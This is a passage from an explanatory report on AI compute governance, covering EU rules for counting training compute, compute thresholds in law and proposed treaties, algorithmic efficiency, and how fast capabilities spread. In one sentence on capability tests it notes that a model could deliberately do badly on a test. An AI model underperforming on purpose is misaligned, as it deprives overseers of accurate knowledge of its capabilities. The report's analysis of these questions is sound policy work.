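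| Does this compute count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | No | No | No |
| Writing non-public synthetic data | Yes, with discarded samples | Only if it depends on the model in training | No rule |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | No | No, if the teacher stays fixed | No rule |
| Training a reward model | No | No, if the reward model stays fixed | No rule |
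| Training separate models that become one | Yes | Yes, but a shared base only once | Yes, if developers then train them together |

All three leave out failed experiments, although developers learn a great deal from them. The Commission argues that these lessons reach the model only through the people who learned them. Counting failed experiments would also give developers a reason to run fewer trials before a large run. The Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so a developer can test a model more thoroughly without bringing it closer to the threshold.

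Erben and colleagues advise against a broader exemption for all training that makes a model safer, because such training often makes the model more capable too, and nobody can draw the line cleanly. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. The preference training of Tülu 405B, for example, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. The Forum is stricter, allowing only approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent.

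### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated all the tokens, generating them took another 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's rules count both amounts, so the student's total is about 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, regardless of how much compute was used to train the teacher.

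A total that leaves out the teacher's compute mainly reflects the last step of training. It seems too low as a measure of what the student can do, since much of the student's ability comes from the teacher. But adding all of the teacher's training compute would make the total too high, especially if the teacher has dozens of students. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to divide the teacher's compute among its students, and they list distillation among the unsolved problems.

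Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what worked, raises a different difficulty because most of the computation can go into the trying. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move during training took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and updating the program on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Under their test, the self-play counts as training compute because the moves depend on the program's state at that moment and would be much less useful to another program.

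The Commission's annex has no separate entry for reinforcement learning. Its rule on non-public synthetic data seems to cover the answers a language model generates during such training, including rejected ones, but the annex doesn't state this explicitly. The annex excludes the training of reward models, the auxiliary models that score those answers.

These gaps mattered less a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so any reasonable rule for counting the rest gave nearly the same total. But about 20 per cent of the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came after pre-training. Erben and colleagues relied on that one case because other leading developers had not published such details. It shows that the share can be large, but it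 is weak evidence about what is typical.

### Merged models and later changes

Developers sometimes combine several existing models into a new one. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Commission counts the training behind all the weights that go into a model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because the combined model may be little more capable than its parts. They concede that developers could exploit this rule. The Commission's rule is harder to exploit, but it overstates what the combined model can do and may discourage a useful technique.

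When the original provider trains a model further after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. If the 70-billion-parameter model starts at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its provider later updates it five times on 2 trillion tokens each, its total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This approach never resets the count, so a provider that updates one model indefinitely will eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if each update is small.

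According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the same model, that threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company that exceeds it has duties only for the changes it made. Because one developer can derive many variants from a single base model, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best variant in each period of, say, six months.

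### Questions that the rules leave open

The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, and the Commission expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology. Erben and colleagues warn that developers, who may plan years ahead, could find that the definition has changed halfway through a training run. But a fixed list would quickly become outdated. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models became common.

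Developers may not be able to get some of the required figures. UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer, contains the output of 17 models, many of them closed systems whose owners have not said how much compute they use. A developer who makes a private dataset in the same way must count the forward passes under the Commission's rules, but doesn't know how many parameters the other companies' models have, and so must either guess or get help from those companies.

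CSET, a Washington think tank, points out that the industry has no consistent practice for measuring and recording compute, and that practices sometimes differ even between divisions of one large company. This means an auditor can't easily compare two developers' totals, even when both have been careful and honest.

### Checking a reported figure from outside

The AI Act requires providers of most general-purpose models to document the computing resources and energy they used, and to give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. It can therefore demand the inputs to both formulas and check whether the results agree.

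Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between the two estimates as evidence that something is wrong. That margin is generous, but even a stricter test could not separate a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10²⁵, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The test also cannot detect fraud, since the developer supplies all the inputs. Estimating chip-hours from energy use adds a useful third figure, but the energy data usually comes from the developer too.

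Compute providers have independent records of which chips a customer rented and for how long. These give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the time for other work. The records are less independent when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. The EU also has a problem getting access to these records, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance.

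A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. A model that scores much higher than expected for its reported compute deserves a closer look, but it may have been distilled from a strong teacher model or have a more efficient design. Employees can report that figures are false, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. Chips that keep trustworthy records of training would give the strongest check, but Erben and colleagues say the technology isn't available yet. Until it is, outsiders can establish only that a reported total is plausible, which may be enough for a model far above or below the threshold but not for one at 1.03 × 10²⁵.

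## Compute thresholds: what a number of operations can stand for

An error of 30 per cent only creates some paperwork if exceeding a compute threshold means notifying a regulator, but it could end a project if the law forbids training above the threshold. Compute thresholds serve both purposes, sometimes with the same number. The European Union applies extra scrutiny at 10²⁵ FLOP, while one proposed international agreement would ban training above that total.

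### Triggers, measurements and caps

A compute threshold can serve as a trigger that identifies which models deserve closer scrutiny. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists compute thresholds alongside capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and risk thresholds, which concern how likely and how severe a harm would be. A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. For example, a large model trained on poor data may exceed a compute threshold but be unable to do anything dangerous. Risk also depends on access, since a model that could help design a pathogen poses more risk if anyone can download it than if its developer keeps it on secure machines. A compute threshold can also serve as a cap, which forbids training above a set number of operations regardless of what tests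 of the finished model would have shown.

### The law in late 2026

The EU AI Act uses a compute threshold to trigger extra duties for providers. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that Article 51 presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The provider can present evidence that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of businesses that use it.

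Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops but gives no formula for doing so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September 2026.

The US federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended when the executive order was revoked, but states have kept the number. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish some information about it and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to combine the same two figures, and Illinois' SB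 315 also has a revenue test.

### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at GovAI, argue that training compute is the best available "initial filter". A developer can estimate it before training starts, so precautions such as protecting the weights can be in place during the run. The calculation takes little effort, and a compute provider can check it without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer who avoids the rule by using less compute with the same methods will usually get a worse model. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms and universities. They add that compute is easy to measure, although the disagreements over synthetic data show that this is less true for models close to the threshold.

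They admit that the link to risk is loose. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. These imperfections compound, so in a simple linear model where each correlation is 0.8 and nothing else connects compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk is only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure like compute should trigger only light duties. They argue that compute should determine who must notify the regulator and test a model, and that the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. Thresholds in other fields work similarly. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users, without assuming that every platform of that size is harmful.

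Capability tests are closer than compute to what regulators care about, but there are good reasons to use compute first. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a failed attempt to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent. A company could also choose favourable tests, or a model could deliberately do badly on a test. These reasons don't establish which compute threshold a regulator should choose.

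### Hooker's objections

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models. She first objects that no government had justified 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Much smaller models already produce toxic text and leak private data, and almost no model then in use exceeded either threshold, so she thought governments should at least say which future dangers they had in mind.

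Her main argument is that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more text. With about 15 trillion tokens, the six-operations formula gives Llama-3 8B some 7 × 10²³ FLOP. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth of the compute, which still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the difference in parameters suggests.

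Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, whereas a regulator wants to know when the model will become dangerous. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others erratically. Researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another model.

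Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what the thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. A filter doesn't have to predict each model's abilities if its only effect is to make somebody check. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar argument about registration, where the main downside of an overly broad rule is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily.

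This answer is convincing for harmless models above the threshold but much less so for dangerous models below it, because the filter determines which models get tested and later tests can't catch those it missed. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps if it learns of them in time. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, also warns that work on large models could draw the regulator's safety staff away from present harms.

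Hooker would replace the fixed number with a moving one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The EU's poverty line moves in a similar way, because it is set at 60 per cent of median income. But regulators could only rank models by risk if all of them had already been measured, and a filter is supposed to avoid that laborious work. The number of models examined would also depend on how many trivial ones developers release. If developers released 1,000 models one year and 2,000 the next, and all the additional ones were small and harmless, the top 5 per cent would grow from 50 to 100 models.

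### When the better model took less compute

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, defended thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI had focused on expanding the later stages of training on a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if it had followed the earlier trend.

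Ranking the two models by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order. A threshold used as a trigger still works as long as both models are above it. But if lawmakers set the threshold right at the frontier, a company's best model may fall below it even though its previous model crossed it.

The GPT-5 case is a bigger problem for one part of Heim and Koessler's proposal, which was that regulators should count only pre-training compute. They argued that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of, that existing scaling laws concerned pre-training, and that recounting every fine-tuned version would be impractical. The last two reasons still have some force, but the first fails if developers move much of their compute to later training. The EU and California both count the later stages, which now looks like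 the better choice. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so GPT-5 may be an exception rather than the start of a decline.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, name four other ways training compute can fail to track capability: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. They treat these as reasons to repair thresholds rather than abandon them. The inference loophole is the hardest to fix because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out, a threshold that included inference compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

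### Regulating the developer

If a company's successive models can fall above or below a compute threshold, it may make more sense to regulate the company. Many of the relevant duties are continuing practices of the organisation, such as protecting weights from theft, letting employees report dangers and deciding who can stop a release. It would be odd for these to lapse because the newest model took less compute. Rules for the whole company could also cover failed experiments, which aren't counted in any model's compute total.

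The American state laws partly adopt this approach. California uses compute to determine which companies are frontier developers, and revenue to determine which of those have heavier duties. The revenue test protects small firms more directly than a compute threshold can, especially as computation gets cheaper.

A revenue threshold also has a gap, because a start-up that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells nothing could train a frontier model and still avoid California's heavier duties. A threshold based on spending on AI research would cover that start-up, but regulators would then have to define AI research, which is at least as open to dispute as how to count FLOP.

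### Moving the number

More and more models will cross any fixed threshold as budgets grow and chips improve. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model with an officially reported total above 10²⁵ FLOP, Inflection-2, and several others estimated to be above it. No developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and the number added each year also rises. If other developers do as OpenAI did with GPT-5, the forecast will be too high.

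*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The forecast implies that this tenfold increase would remove only about half of the models from the threshold's coverage by the end of 2028, so it would give regulators only temporary relief.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to keep watching a given level of capability should lower the threshold as methods improve, because developers then need less compute to reach that level. But more companies will also be able to reach that level, and a lower threshold would cover many with little money for compliance. A regulator who cares mostly about unfamiliar dangers should raise the threshold with the frontier and stop covering older models once they prove safe. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act points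 towards the second approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

They also find a likely confusion in Article 51(3), which mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Cheaper computation lets more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more dangerous. Cheaper computation may justify raising the threshold to save regulators and companies work, so long as the regulator admits that it is accepting more risk.

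### Caps in proposed treaties

The choice of number matters far more for a cap, and proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals on international agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the limits open. The other four, all from 2025, are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

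| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would have banned the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would have required a licence. The proposal with the strictest limit would also have ruled out Falcon 180B and placed GPT-3 within its monitored range.

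At Miotti and colleagues' proposed speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a computer would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the limit on speed would stop most developers long before the limit on training did. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same run would take less than four months.

Better algorithms could make a permitted amount of compute more dangerous later, and a low cap leaves more margin for this. But a low cap also forbids much of what companies already do and is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that caps will need to be lowered as methods improve, and conclude that finding undeclared facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail once caps are lowered.

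## Algorithmic efficiency and the spread of capabilities

Caps on training compute would have to come down over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers define progress differently.

### Better chips and better methods

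In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to distinguish two causes of falling costs. The first is hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, which doubled about every two years for AI chips. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as methods need less compute to reach a given level of performance. On this test, the compute needed halved every nine months. These rates are equivalent to factors of 1.4 and 2.5 a year, so together they should cut the cost about 160-fold in four years, while the actual fall was slightly more than 200-fold.

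In the notation of Pilz and colleagues, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, and b operations yield performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). A legal threshold is a value of b, so only better methods, which change f_a, can change the performance of a run at the threshold.

A training run's effective compute is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. If a new method needs a fifth of the compute that the older one did, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress" because better training data also saves compute and may account for most of the gains.

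### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues derive two effects from their model. Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). They illustrate this with a hypothetical "Capability X". At first, nobody can train a model that has it. An efficiency gain then lets the largest developers train one, and later gains let mid-sized companies and finally individuals do the same, by which time the largest developers have better models.

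This conclusion depends on the basic model's simplifying assumptions that every actor's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods, and nobody can use a model they didn't train. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, an increase that few others could have matched. It also published the design of GPT-2 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4. The third assumption overstates the leaders' advantage, because a developer may publish its model's weights or someone may steal them.

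Faster algorithmic progress can also shorten the time for which leaders alone have a capability, even if their lead in performance doesn't shrink. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) find in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the capabilities of language models rise roughly with the logarithm of training compute. If so, a new method that multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor leaves the capability gaps between them unchanged. But a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and in only 1.7 years if it improves 16-fold a year.

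Larger developers lose their lead in performance if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them and smaller developers have caught up. Something similar could happen with misuse, since a model doesn't need to be the best available to help with an attack.

The largest training run does not always produce the best model. GPT-5, which probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. It calls both estimates speculative, but their ratio would have to be off by more than a factor of seven to reverse the order. The claim that leaders stay ahead therefore seems safer for the few best-funded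 developers as a group than for whichever of them uses the most compute.

### Measuring progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates progress at the frontier from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. To measure it, researchers have to estimate what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with it. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up progress is easier to observe and matters more for the spread of capabilities. It may also be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output.

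For some time the usual estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency was about 3-fold a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and others of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a guess of 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3-fold from the falling price of using open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guess and a price trend don't measure the same thing as a study of training runs. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to the Epoch AI post, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower if that assumption is wrong.

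Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper raises the central estimate to about 6-fold a year. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. The parameter k is the benefit of extra compute. They estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation differ in size but share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

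That value of k comes from only twelve models, and small errors in it greatly change the estimate of progress. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives 4.5-fold progress and a k of 0.12 gives 12-fold. The three generations of Llama produced central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50. A second measure, which tracks the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, gives about 9-fold.

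The MIRI researcher avoided k altogether by taking a series of scores on another combined benchmark and, for each score, fitting a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave nearly 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and several relied on only two or three models. The choice of score also matters in older work. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that an earlier estimate for image classifiers might change about tenfold depending on whether one picks an easy or a difficult level of performance.

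Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6-fold estimate, criticised the post's method because newer models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, and because comparing training compute leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer. Yet he agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up. Despite their disagreement about method, he and the researcher made fairly similar forecasts of how much compute it would take, a year later, to match a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah expected 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and the researcher expected 1.9 × 10²³, a 20-fold reduction.

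### Gains that depend on scale

These methods mostly assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with newer and older techniques. Most individual improvements saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains multiply to a 22-fold saving, but using the improvements together achieved only an 8-fold saving.

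The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Compared with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, it needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from this to the 2023 trend level of compute for notable models, which was far below that year's largest training runs. At that scale, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. For small training runs, they put the total gain below 100-fold.

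This favours large developers more than the basic model of Pilz and colleagues does, because the same discovery helps a developer more if it has a bigger cluster. It also makes past rates of progress a worse guide to future ones. If much of the measured progress came from running transformers at larger scale, a capability that already depends on a transformer may not become cheaper at the same rate.

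The result needs confirming at larger scale. The Epoch AI newsletter post notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³, and that the experiments left out better data and later training. The post gives a personal best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year for all training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but cautions that this guess might change from day to day.

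### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study of pre-training | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | Personal guess in Epoch AI's newsletter | 1 year | 2 years |
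| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 1.1 years |

At the H100 prices that Sastry and colleagues used, the cost of the run would fall from about $520 million to $52 million. If chip price-performance also kept doubling every two years, the cost in the slowest row of the table would fall to about $25 million, because hardware would have two years to get cheaper.

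Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so their 6-fold estimate may be too low for developers who can distill a leader's model. The compute required falls to 10²⁵ FLOP in seven months at the high end of their range and never falls that far at the low end. A regulator can reasonably plan for one to two years but shouldn't rely on having that long.

### How fast capabilities have spread

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 133 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Training compute therefore fell sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8-fold a year. A more recent pair of models gives a rate of about 6.5-fold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 142, and Kimi K2.5, released eleven months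 later by the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 148.

Two pairs of models don't establish a trend. They understate progress because the newer model in each pair is also better, but they may overstate it if the estimates leave out compute from later training, as most such estimates do. They still show a problem with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since by these estimates each older model is above the threshold and the better model that followed is below it.

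Distillation explains some of the speed. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation requires a teacher that already has the capability, so it helps followers far more than leaders. Leading developers can also slow distillation by restricting who uses their models, which rules about chips would not do. The MIRI post, for example, mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

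Most people don't need to train a model if somebody publishes the weights of a good one for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. Both figures are probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

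The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months, measured in October 2026.

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a university group with a thousandth of the leader's compute would have to wait 6.3 years to train an equivalent model. At 16-fold a year, it would wait 2.5 years. The group can download an equivalent model within months, though it would still need compute to run it. For actors like this, the decision to publish weights currently matters much more than the rate of algorithmic progress, although efficiency helps determine how soon a well-funded open-weight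 developer has a model to publish.

### From prevention to delay

Heim's 2021 series set a goal of restricting less cautious actors' access to compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, these restrictions will gradually stop working. Pilz and colleagues therefore focus on the "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors. This is also why the 2024 report asked what society should do with the extra time.

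Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models thoroughly and tell governments what they find. Governments could then protect society in ways that don't depend on controlling the model. For example, if a model can help design a pathogen, governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and control the sale of laboratory equipment. Developers could also use their best models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Publishing the weights would end the critical period immediately, so Pilz and colleagues would give them only to responsible researchers.

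AISI describes the gap between open and closed models in similar terms, as "preparation time" for cyber defenders. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months gives defenders a chance to repair many systems before open models reach the same capability. It is probably too short to pass and implement a law on DNA screening, so measures of that kind would have to begin before anyone finds the capability they guard against.

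By these estimates, to keep marking the same level of capability, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years of 3-fold progress a year, or to 3.9 × 10²² after two years of 16-fold progress a year. A training run of the smaller size costs about $200,000 at the H100 prices above, which many university departments could afford. This is a strong reason to let the threshold follow the frontier instead and deal with older capabilities by other means.

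A treaty cap can't follow the frontier in this way, because its purpose is to hold capability down. But the cap would probably slow efficiency gains. Followers would have no stronger model to distil, and methods whose benefits grow with scale would save less compute. Rates of efficiency gain measured without a cap may therefore overestimate the rate under one.

### Whether compute controls are futile

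Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that export controls and access restrictions can't by themselves prevent highly capable models from appearing. His main example is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek developed under severe export restrictions and claimed rivaled leading American models at a fraction of the cost. He adds that many people can now run and modify small open models on their own machines, where training-compute thresholds don't affect them. In his view, restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards places where nobody can see what they do.

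The efficiency estimates make this objection more precise. Restrictions delay developers for less time when methods improve faster. A control that cuts a developer's compute to a tenth sets the developer back by 2.1 years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but by only ten months if it improves 16-fold.

The usual reply is that a delay of months is still valuable, and that it persists for as long as the control lasts because the restricted developer's rivals benefit from the same algorithmic improvements. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a developer with fewer chips can get close to a level others have already reached, but not what DeepSeek could have done with more chips. Gomes still wants compute to be governed, through safeguards built into the hardware, so that people can share models widely while somebody can still check how the chips are used.

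Which side is right depends largely on the danger. In a contest between states, or between attackers and defenders of computer networks, relative strength matters, so a lasting lag of even ten months could be valuable. But a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous however much better the leading models are. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a pathogen that a somewhat weaker one helped create. They think governments may have to restrict the development of such capabilities early, perhaps with a moratorium on particular kinds of research. They also consider a joint pause by leading developers, but expect it to work only while few actors have the capability.

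## Inference compute

Shah said the MIRI post left out inference compute, the compute a model uses when it answers. Inference compute has mattered more since late 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better the longer it computes before replying.

### One answer, all users and the developer's own use

People use "inference compute" to mean three different amounts. Per-answer compute is what a model uses on one request. Serving compute is the total for all customers over some period. Internal compute is what a developer uses to run models inside its own company, for instance to write code, analyse experiments or generate training data.

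At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 10,000-token answer. Serving a billion such answers a day would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP daily, or 10²⁵ in five days. Using the model to write 5 trillion tokens of training data would take another 10²⁴ FLOP. With a fixed number of chips, these uses compete, and spending ten times as much compute on each answer means serving a tenth as many.

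### How more computation improves an answer

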